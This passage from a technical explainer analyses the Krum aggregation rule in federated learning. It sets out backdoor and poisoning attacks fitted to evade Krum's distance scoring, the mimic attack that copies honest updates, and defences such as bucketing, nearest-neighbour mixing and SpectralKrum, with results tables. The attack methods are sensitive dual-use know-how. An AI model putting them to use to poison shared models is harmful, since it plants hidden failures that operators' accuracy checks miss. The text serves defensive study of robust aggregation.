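| Bulyan | 95.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 100 | 52.5 | 95.1 |

The 7.3% under averaging probably means that the model learned no backdoor. With ten classes, about a tenth of the test images would belong to class 0 anyway, unless the test left that class out.

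Krum had almost no chance of rejecting these updates. In the distance model, the squared distance between the malicious vector and an honest update is at most 1.12dσ², allowing for the cap of 0.2σ per parameter and the error in a mean estimated from 12 updates. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ². In units of dσ², each attacker scores about 29 and each honest participant about 63.

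Averaging did well because it diluted the shift from 0.2σ to about 0.05σ, but attackers can compensate with a larger shift. In another experiment on MNIST, Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight in the loss. The backdoor then succeeded in 100% of cases under averaging, with ordinary accuracy still at 95.6%. Averaging dilutes a 1σ shift to about 0.24σ, close to the 0.2σ that was enough under Krum. The other rules lost more ordinary accuracy in this setting, so the best attack against Krum uses a smaller shift than the best attack against averaging.

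The attackers also tried a simpler backdoor, meant to make the model give a wrong label to one particular image. The model gave that label more than 95% of the time, with similar results under all four rules, including averaging.

These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated February 2019. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Baruch and colleagues state that attackers who make up less than 25% of participants can introduce backdoors without hurting accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but that accuracy drops on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 claim fits poorly with the first version, where accuracy under Krum was seven points below that of the unattacked model. Krum itself may account for some of that gap, because the unattacked model used averaging and the first version gives no result for Krum without an attack.

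In their NeurIPS abstract, Baruch and colleagues also say the attack requires the variance among honest gradients to be "high enough". The cap is a multiple of σ, so larger batches or participant momentum should leave less room for a backdoor, as they do for an untargeted shift. But the attackers needed only 0.2σ on MNIST, so the noise might have to fall several-fold before the cap excludes the backdoor.

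### Two results from August 2026

Two papers published in August 2026 appear to contradict each other. In one, a backdoor succeeded in every case under Krum, and in the other, Krum kept almost all of it out.

#### A backdoor fitted to Krum

In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) trained a network with about 270,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. Each round, the server drew 10 of 100 participants, 3 of them malicious, and set f to 3, the most that Krum permits with 10 updates. The attackers couldn't see the honest updates. In the new attack, they used their own data to estimate where honest updates would lie closest together, and shaped the backdoored update to land there. The table gives the attack success rate after 100 rounds, in percent.

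| Attack | Averaging | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled backdoor | 98.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Constrain-and-scale | 100 | 76.0 | 99.5 |
| Fitted to Krum | 95.6 | 100 | 99.7 |

Both versions of Krum reject the crude scaled backdoor, as they do other long vectors. Under Multi-Krum, however, the 2018 constrain-and-scale method is enough to make the final model give the attacker's label to almost every triggered image. Few malicious updates have to pass for this to happen. With the comparison attack, presumably constrain-and-scale, Multi-Krum included only 62 of the 300 malicious updates sent over 100 rounds. Fitting the update to Krum's scoring raised this to 175 but hardly changed the success rate, though it helped against the original Krum.

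Under the fitted attack, Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds, up from 9 under the comparison attack. Random selection from ten updates, three of them malicious, would pick a malicious one in about 30 rounds, so the attack left Krum doing about as well as chance. This was enough for the attack to succeed because the backdoor survived the rounds in which Krum selected honest updates. Even with one malicious participant per round, the final success rate was 98.2%.

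In the untargeted attacks, a rule that picks an honest update in 71% of rounds would repair much of the damage. Honest updates don't repair a backdoor in the same way, because they contain nothing about the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that, under averaging, backdoors planted late in training last a long time, while those planted in the first rounds soon disappear.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Subramanian and colleagues report no repeated runs for these results, and the success rates they give are from the last round. Under Krum, constrain-and-scale averaged 92% once it had taken effect, with a standard deviation of 13 points between rounds, so its final 76% was lower than usual. Ordinary accuracy reached 94%, which is surprisingly high for such a small network. But the increase from 7.9% to 76% or more is far too large to be explained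 by fluctuations between rounds, and the fitted attack also exceeded 98% on MNIST and on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters.

#### A backdoor in aircraft engines

The other result comes from Mitra and colleagues' aircraft-engine experiments, in which four operators, one of them malicious, train a model. The model also predicts whether an engine is about to fail. The trigger is an unusually low reading from one temperature sensor, and the attacker wants the model to classify any failing engine with that reading as healthy. The success rate is the share of failing engines misclassified this way. The table gives means over five seeds, in percent, with standard deviations in the first row.

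| Setting | Averaging | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9 ± 7.9 | 49.8 ± 22.1 | 6.4 ± 10.0 |
| Six operators | 45.8 | 11.6 | 3.4 |
| Four operators, harder data | 99.9 | 92.6 | 16.1 |

In the main setting, Krum cut the backdoor's success rate about fifteenfold, to 6.4%, and in two of the five seeds the backdoor never worked. Some of the remaining successes may be failing engines that the model would have missed even without a backdoor. On the harder data, where engines fly under six operating conditions instead of one, Krum cut the success rate only sixfold.

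Krum's results varied much more under untargeted attacks. The prediction error averaged 23.8 cycles with a standard deviation of 10.0, because four seeds ended near 19 and one near 41. Mitra and colleagues attribute the bad seed to Krum repeatedly selecting the update of an honest operator whose model fitted poorly. The average and standard deviation were identical whether the attackers swapped labels or multiplied gradients by −2 or −10, so the variation evidently came from Krum's choice among honest operators and not from the attack.

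The study also tested whether honest operators are protected when each operator keeps the last layers of its model private and shares only the rest. This helped little, as the backdoor still succeeded in 63% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 100% depending on the seed. The backdoor evidently sits in the shared layers, and applying Krum to those layers lowered the success rate to 2.8%.

#### Why the results differ

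The malicious operator in the aircraft study did not adapt to Krum. It relabelled some of its data, trained normally and sent the result. Mitra and colleagues describe this update as having no anomaly in length or direction, but Krum rejected it so consistently that it must have stood out from the others. They consider the fixed trigger their study's most important limitation, and cite a 2026 paper by Foroughi and colleagues in which attackers who poisoned only a few layers got past Multi-Krum with success rates of up to 97%.

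*Bypassing Krum* provides the best evidence that adapting the attack is decisive, because the success rate rose from 7.9% to 100% while the rule, the participants and the data stayed the same. No such comparison exists for the aircraft data, so an adapted attack might fail there for other reasons.

One such reason is the small number of participants. Each Krum score here counts only the nearest neighbour, so the two operators whose updates lie closest together always tie for the lowest score, and Krum outputs one of their updates. Krum can therefore choose the attacker's update only if it belongs to that pair. Two honest operators held engines with one type of fault, while the attacker and the remaining operator held engines with two types. If the first two usually sent the most similar updates, Krum would have excluded the attacker whether or not it planted a backdoor. The operators were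 also the same in every round, so a pair that was closest once could stay closest. In *Bypassing Krum*, the participants were redrawn each round, which gave the attackers another chance.

The number of colluders explains less of the difference. The aircraft study had only one attacker, but one malicious participant per round was also enough to get past Krum in *Bypassing Krum*. Krum's formal conditions don't explain the difference either. Krum worked in the aircraft study with four participants, one fewer than the original guarantee requires at f = 1, and failed in *Bypassing Krum* with ten, which is enough at f = 3.

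To craft an update that Krum accepts, attackers also need suitable data. Subramanian and colleagues assume that the attackers' data resemble the honest participants' data, and they expect the attack to weaken if the attackers estimate the honest updates badly or if those updates lie very close together. The attack's success rate was still 98.2% in their most uneven data split. An aircraft operator whose fleet differs from its competitors' would probably find it harder to estimate the honest updates, but nobody has measured how much harder.

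### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor

An operator measures accuracy on held-out data that don't contain the trigger. Even a trigger that occurs naturally is too rare to change the accuracy noticeably. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only 30 green cars in CIFAR-10 and kept three of them for testing. If an operator's test set of 10,000 images contained those three cars and the model labelled all three as birds, accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points.

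In the aircraft study, the model trained with averaging had an error of 16.9 cycles with the backdoor and 16.6 without it, well within the variation between seeds. Mitra and colleagues also report a significance test that found no difference, but with five seeds that test can't give a p-value below 0.06, so its result adds little evidence. The problem is clearer in the failure classifier, whose F1 score (a number between 0 and 1 that combines missed failures and false alarms) was 0.89 on ordinary data and 0.09 on the same data with the trigger.

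Krum makes accuracy even less informative about backdoors, because the rule itself can lower accuracy and make it fluctuate. If a model reaches only 52.5% on CIFAR-10, an operator without a reference can't tell whether the cause is a backdoor, the aggregation rule or a hard task. In *Bypassing Krum*, the model without a working backdoor ended at 84.0% under Krum and the fully backdoored one at 91.8%, so an operator who chose between them by test accuracy would have deployed the backdoored model.

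Mitra and colleagues recommend testing models on triggered inputs as well. This is useful for researchers comparing defences, who plant the trigger themselves, but an operator has to guess it. An operator with a few dozen sensors may be able to try extreme readings on each, although a trigger could combine several. For a word predictor, the trigger can be any phrase, and a test that omits that phrase will show nothing unusual.

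## What happens when honest participants hold different data?

Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum's guarantee for honest updates drawn from one distribution. When participants hold different data, an honest update differs from the overall gradient g both because of mini-batch noise and because that participant's own gradient differs from g. The mean square of the difference between the two gradients is the G² in the convergence bounds, so the mean squared distance from an honest update to g grows from dσ² to dσ² + G².

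The squared error that (f, κ)-robustness permits grows in proportion to the variance of the honest gradients. In the million-parameter model with 51 participants and f = 12, Krum's output may lie up to 29 units from the honest mean if the data are identical. If the participants' own gradients typically lie 20 units from g, the limit rises to 65. If all twelve attackers send the same vector, Krum now accepts it up to about 30 units from g instead of 13.6.

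Larger batches help much less when honest participants hold different data. Making batches 100 times as large reduced the earlier 29 units to 2.9, but it reduces the 65 only to 58. Momentum has the same limitation.

### One update serves one participant's data

Suppose seven participants are all honest but hold two kinds of data. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the other three send −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1. The server sets f = 2, so each score uses the three nearest neighbours.

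| Update | Three nearest others | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (each of two) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | **0.02** |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.06 |
| −0.9 | −1.0, −1.1, 0.9 | 3.29 |
| −1.0 | −0.9, −1.1, 0.9 | 3.63 |
| −1.1 | −1.0, −0.9, 0.9 | 4.05 |

Krum outputs 1.0, although the mean is 0.14. The three participants in the smaller group each have only two neighbours in that group, so each must also count one from the larger group.

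When updates form two tight, well-separated groups of unequal size, Krum picks from the larger group in every round. Krum scores each update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so a group can supply all the neighbours its members need only if it has at least n − f − 1 members. Two groups can both do that only if n is at most 2f + 2, which Krum's condition rules out. The smaller group's updates therefore always count more neighbours from the other group than the larger group's updates do, which gives them worse scores. Training then minimises the larger group's loss and never uses the smaller group's updates.

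Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed the effect on MNIST without any attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before in both the training and test sets, then sorted the training images by digit and split them among the participants. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and Krum 89.9%. The three most common digits make up about 88% of such data, so a model can score nearly 90% while misclassifying most images of the other seven. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit, a model that classified only those three correctly would score about 30%.

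#### The 2023 comparison

Li and colleagues compared eight robust rules in 2023, with 20 participants. For the uneven split, they divided each class at random into very unequal shares, so every participant lacked some classes. They trained a small transformer on CIFAR-10 and a two-layer network on MNIST. Participants sent either single gradients or the result of 50 local steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column adds five attackers who use the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*.

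| Task and type of update | Averaging, same data | Averaging, different data | Krum, same data | Krum, different data | Krum, different data, small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradients | 97.1 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 78.6 | 93.8 |
| MNIST, local steps | 98.1 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 73.1 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, gradients | 82.4 | 81.2 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, local steps | 80.2 | 63.4 | 72.0 | 27.1 | 47.4 |

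On CIFAR-10 with single gradients, Krum did no better than guessing, even without an attack. Li and colleagues suggest that Krum and similar rules select a single update, which is a poor estimate of the overall trend when participants' data differ.

In three of the four rows, the attack improved Krum's model. With 5 attackers among 20 participants, the attack's usual formula gives a shift of only about 0.25 standard deviations, so the attackers send a vector close to the mean of the honest updates. That vector reflects every honest participant's data, which no single honest update does, and Krum seems to have chosen it often.

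Krum still rejects crude attacks when honest participants hold different data. On MNIST with local steps, its accuracy was the same 74.81% under large Gaussian noise, sign flipping, and a reversed gradient scaled by 100. Krum almost certainly rejected the attackers' updates each time, since such different attacks would otherwise have produced different accuracies. But a reversed gradient scaled by 0.5 got through and lowered accuracy to 42.0%.

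The trimmed mean scored much higher than Krum in this comparison, reaching 81.0% on CIFAR-10 with gradients, different data and no attackers. But its MNIST results without attackers equal those of plain averaging to two decimals, so Li and colleagues probably turned trimming off for the runs without attackers. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers can't choose the setting that way.

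Krum's choice can also vary between runs, as it did in the aircraft-engine study. Mitra and colleagues advise anyone using Krum against untargeted attacks to expect more variation between runs than with the median or trimmed mean.

### The mimic attack

When honest updates differ, attackers don't need to send false ones. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all malicious participants copy one honest participant's update. No distance test can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. To hide the duplication, the attackers can vary each copy slightly, as in Fang's attack.

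Attackers can make Krum select an update from a minority of honest participants by copying it. Suppose that five of seven participants are honest and send −1.0, −0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.22. Two attackers copy −1.0, so the smaller honest group appears to have four members. The update −1.0 then scores 0.01, while the lowest score among the positive updates is 3.29. Krum outputs the update with the lowest score, which is −1.0.

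The attackers can copy any honest participant, but copying some does more harm than copying others. Karimireddy and colleagues have the attackers watch the honest updates for roughly one pass through the data, find the direction in which they vary most, and then copy the participant farthest along it. An attacker that can't see the honest updates could probably get a similar effect by having all its machines train correctly on the same narrow set of data.

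Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 5 attackers among 25 participants, equal numbers of each digit and three seeds. With identical data, Krum reached 90.4% accuracy. With images sorted by digit, it reached 37.3%, compared with 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median, 78.9% for the geometric median and 92.7% for plain averaging. Averaging is hardly affected because the copies only raise one participant's weight from 1/25 to 6/25. The comparison doesn't include Krum on the same sorted data without attackers, so the attack may not account for all of Krum's loss.

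An attack can benefit from uneven data even if it was not designed for it. In another of their experiments, a few of 20 participants trained on swapped labels, and Krum almost always selected an update from one of these participants. The malicious participants had images of all ten digits, while each honest participant had images of only one or two digits, so the malicious updates were probably nearer the middle than any honest update.

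### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, mixes the updates before the server applies Krum:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups ("buckets") of s.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It runs Krum, or another rule, on the n/s averages.

Averaging honest updates in buckets of s divides the mean squared distance between two honest inputs by s. The server reshuffles the updates every round, so over time each participant's updates are averaged with everyone else's. But a single malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the malicious share of the inputs can grow by a factor of s.

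For Krum, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing limits the expected squared error to a constant times (f/n)ρ², where ρ² is the mean squared distance between honest updates. This limit shrinks as the number of attackers falls, which is not possible with plain Krum. The proof requires that fewer than a quarter of the buckets be contaminated. With buckets of two, fewer than an eighth of the participants can be malicious, or at most 6 of 51. If 12 of 51 are malicious, buckets of two leave 26 inputs, of which up to 12 may be contaminated. This violates even Krum's own requirement that 2f + 2 be less than n, since both are 26.

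In the experiments with s = 2, Krum's accuracy on the skewed digits without attackers rose from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the mimic attack, Krum's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.2%, still far below averaging. The geometric median's gain under the same attack, from 78.9% to 91.2%, was smaller but more useful in practice.

The distance model may explain why Krum gained so little. Two buckets that each contain a copy of the same update share that half, so the mean squared distance between them is ρ²/4, compared with ρ²/2 between two honest buckets. With 13 buckets, five of them containing a copy, and f = 5, each score counts six neighbours. A contaminated bucket then scores about 2ρ² and an honest one 3ρ². Krum therefore tends to select a contaminated bucket, and half of Krum's output is then the copied update. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping, which reached 91.5% under this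 attack without bucketing and 92.6% with it.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* objects that bucketing depends on luck. In the first example of this section, the shuffle could pair 1.0 with 1.0, 0.9 with 1.1 and −1.0 with −1.1, and the two groups would remain as far apart as before. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
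2. It replaces the update with the average of those n − f.
3. It runs Krum, or another rule, on the n mixed vectors.

With seven participants and f = 2, each mixed vector averages five updates, which is more than either group contains. In the first example, the four positive updates all become 0.62 and the three negative ones become −0.22. Krum then outputs 0.62 instead of 1.0, which cuts its distance from the mean of 0.14 by almost half. In the mimic example, it outputs −0.6 instead of −1.0. This is closer to the honest mean of 0.22, but the server still updates the model in the wrong direction.

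The proof rests on how much the sets being averaged overlap. Any two sets of n − f updates differ in at most f members. Each honest participant's mixed vector is therefore the honest mean with at most f of its n − f terms exchanged, and a malicious update can enter only if it is closer than the honest update it displaces. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the mixed honest vectors have a mean squared distance from the original honest mean of at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. If a rule has coefficient κ, adding the mixing step gives

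$$\kappa' \;\le\; \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

Mixing lowers the paper's bound for Krum when attackers are a small share of participants. With 51 participants and f = 1, the bound falls from 6.1 to 1.1. At f = 5 it is 6.7 with or without mixing, and at f = 12 it rises from 8.7 to 24. The proof therefore shows no improvement with 12 attackers, though mixing doesn't necessarily make Krum worse there.

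*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) criticises both bucketing and mixing for adding computation and for sometimes lowering the share of attackers a rule can tolerate. The second criticism clearly applies to bucketing, but less to mixing, whose guarantee holds whenever f is below n/2. Mixing needs all the pairwise distances, but computing them for the original updates takes no more work than Krum itself.

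### The error that no rule can remove

If one participant's update looks strange, the server can't tell whether it came from an attacker or an honest participant with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy and colleagues formalize this problem by proving that, for any training method, there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least a constant times (f/n)G². Neither more rounds nor exact gradients lower this bound.

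Nearest-neighbour mixing reaches this limit up to a constant factor, provided f stays a fixed distance below n/2. Bucketing does the same in expectation over the shuffles, but it tolerates fewer attackers. The remaining error can still be large. In the million-parameter model with G = 20 and 12 attackers among 51, (f/n)G² is 94, which corresponds to a gradient about 10 units long before applying the unknown constant.

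The limit comes from a worst case in which participants still disagree at the best solution. A large enough model may be able to fit everyone's data at once, and then all honest gradients shrink to zero together. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can converge fully if the differences between participants shrink in proportion to the overall gradient:

$$G^2 \;\le\; B^2\|g\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad B^2<\frac{1}{60\,c\,f/n},$$

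where c is the constant in the rule's own error bound. If c were 1 and a fifth of the participants malicious, participants' gradients could differ from g by no more than 29% of its length. That seems far too strict for participants who each hold one or two digits. Karimireddy and colleagues did find that B² fell as they widened their network, so larger models at least move in the right direction.

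### How much the repairs help

*Fixing by Mixing* compared the two repairs on MNIST with 4 attackers among 17 participants and a very uneven split of the digits. Participants sent momentum, and the attackers tuned the strength of the small shift and the reversed gradient. The table gives the highest accuracy during training, in percent, averaged over five seeds. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

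| Attack | Krum | Krum with bucketing | Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Inner product manipulation | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Label flipping | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Sign flipping | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Mimic | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

Mixing did best in every row, mostly by much more than the variation between seeds. But the set-up put bucketing at a disadvantage. The reported results imply buckets of two, which leave nine inputs, and up to four of these can be contaminated, the most that any rule can handle. Bucketing might do better against fewer attackers. With 2 attackers among 17 on CIFAR-10, Krum with bucketing still had lower accuracy than the mixed rules under *A Little Is Enough*, but the gap under label flipping was small.

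The small shift left Krum's accuracy at chance level here but improved it in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Tuning probably explains the difference, since a larger shift can still pass Krum when honest updates are widely scattered.

The mimic attack was the weakest of the five in this table, although it had cut Krum's accuracy to 37.3% in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment. They sorted the images strictly by digit, used no momentum and averaged accuracy over the last 150 rounds instead of taking the best. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that mimic was often the most damaging of five attacks in its experiments, which included Multi-Krum, whether with bucketing, with mixing or with neither. Its attackers choose their target differently, copying the honest outlier with the largest number of honest updates around it. The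 damage from mimicry thus depends heavily on whom the attackers copy.

### SpectralKrum

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, tried to separate honest disagreement from attack by using earlier rounds. Their starting point is that the combined updates of successive rounds mostly vary along a few directions. The server does the following:

1. It keeps the outputs of the last 50 rounds and drops the longest and shortest tenth.
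2. It applies principal component analysis to the rest and collects up to 50 of the resulting directions in a matrix U.
3. It projects each new update V onto those directions, which gives a short vector UᵀV.
4. It computes Krum scores from the short vectors and keeps the n − f − 2 best updates.
5. It measures how much of each remaining update lies outside the chosen directions, $\rho(V)=\|V-UU^{\top}V\|$, and discards those above a threshold taken from past outputs.
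6. It averages what is left. If nothing is left, it uses the update with the smallest ρ.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, split very unevenly among 100 participants, and a small network with about 10,000 parameters. The server drew ten participants per round. Tripathi and colleagues compared SpectralKrum with eight other rules in seven settings, six with attacks and one without, over more than 56,000 training rounds in total. The table gives results with two attackers. Accuracy is a percentage averaged over all rounds, so it is lower than the final accuracy. The "steering" column gives results for an attack designed to stay within the directions in U.

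| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | "Min-Max" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

Krum's accuracy was about 27% with or without an attack, so the uneven data caused its low accuracy here. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, was nearly twice as accurate. The geometric median did best in most columns, but in Li and colleagues' comparison it reached only 28.0% on CIFAR-10 when participants took local steps and held different data, about the same as Krum.

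Tripathi and colleagues say that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds the other rules on sign flipping. It came fourth of nine, within about two and a half points of the best, so "matches" is fair, but it exceeded only the weaker rules. They report no consistent advantage on label flipping and Min-Max, where it came seventh and fifth. Their "Min-Max" is actually the formula from *A Little Is Enough*, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the honest mean.

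#### Why the projection helps against only some attacks

A flipped update −V has exactly the same ρ as V, so the check in step 5 can't distinguish them. Any benefit has to come from computing Krum scores on the short vectors. Noise in directions unrelated to g makes a reversed gradient harder to detect. Projecting 10,000 parameters onto 50 directions removes 99.5% of the squared noise, if the noise is spread evenly, but keeps all of g if g lies along those directions. In the distance model, if 12 attackers among 51 participants all send −g, projection means they pass only when the gradient is shorter than about 0.05 times the typical noise, down from 0.68 times. The gain is smaller when honest participants also disagree along the 50 directions, as they probably do with uneven data.

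A participant that flips labels trains normally, but on the wrong labels. Its update changes the same weights as an honest one, since learning to call cats dogs uses much the same parts of the network as learning to tell them apart. The projection therefore keeps the harmful part. Such an update doesn't stand out among updates from honest participants who each have data for only a few classes.

A small shift in every parameter survives for another reason. If the shift and the honest noise are both spread evenly, the projection shrinks them by the same factor, so Krum can still select the malicious vector. If the shift is below one standard deviation, the malicious vector also has a lower ρ than the honest updates, so step 5 favours the attackers.

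The measurements only partly fit this account. Compared with no attack, SpectralKrum's accuracy was 5.5 points lower under label flipping but 4.2 points higher under Min-Max. Its low rank in the Min-Max column therefore reflects weak ordinary training more than damage from the attack. The threshold in step 5 may be one cause of that weak training. Past outputs have a low ρ because they are mostly averages and the server chose the directions to fit them. Individual updates from participants with unusual data may nearly all exceed such a threshold, which would leave the server with a single update, as in Krum.

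SpectralKrum took 1.3 seconds of server time per round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum was more accurate in six of the seven settings and equally accurate in the seventh, an attack that slowly shifts the stored directions.
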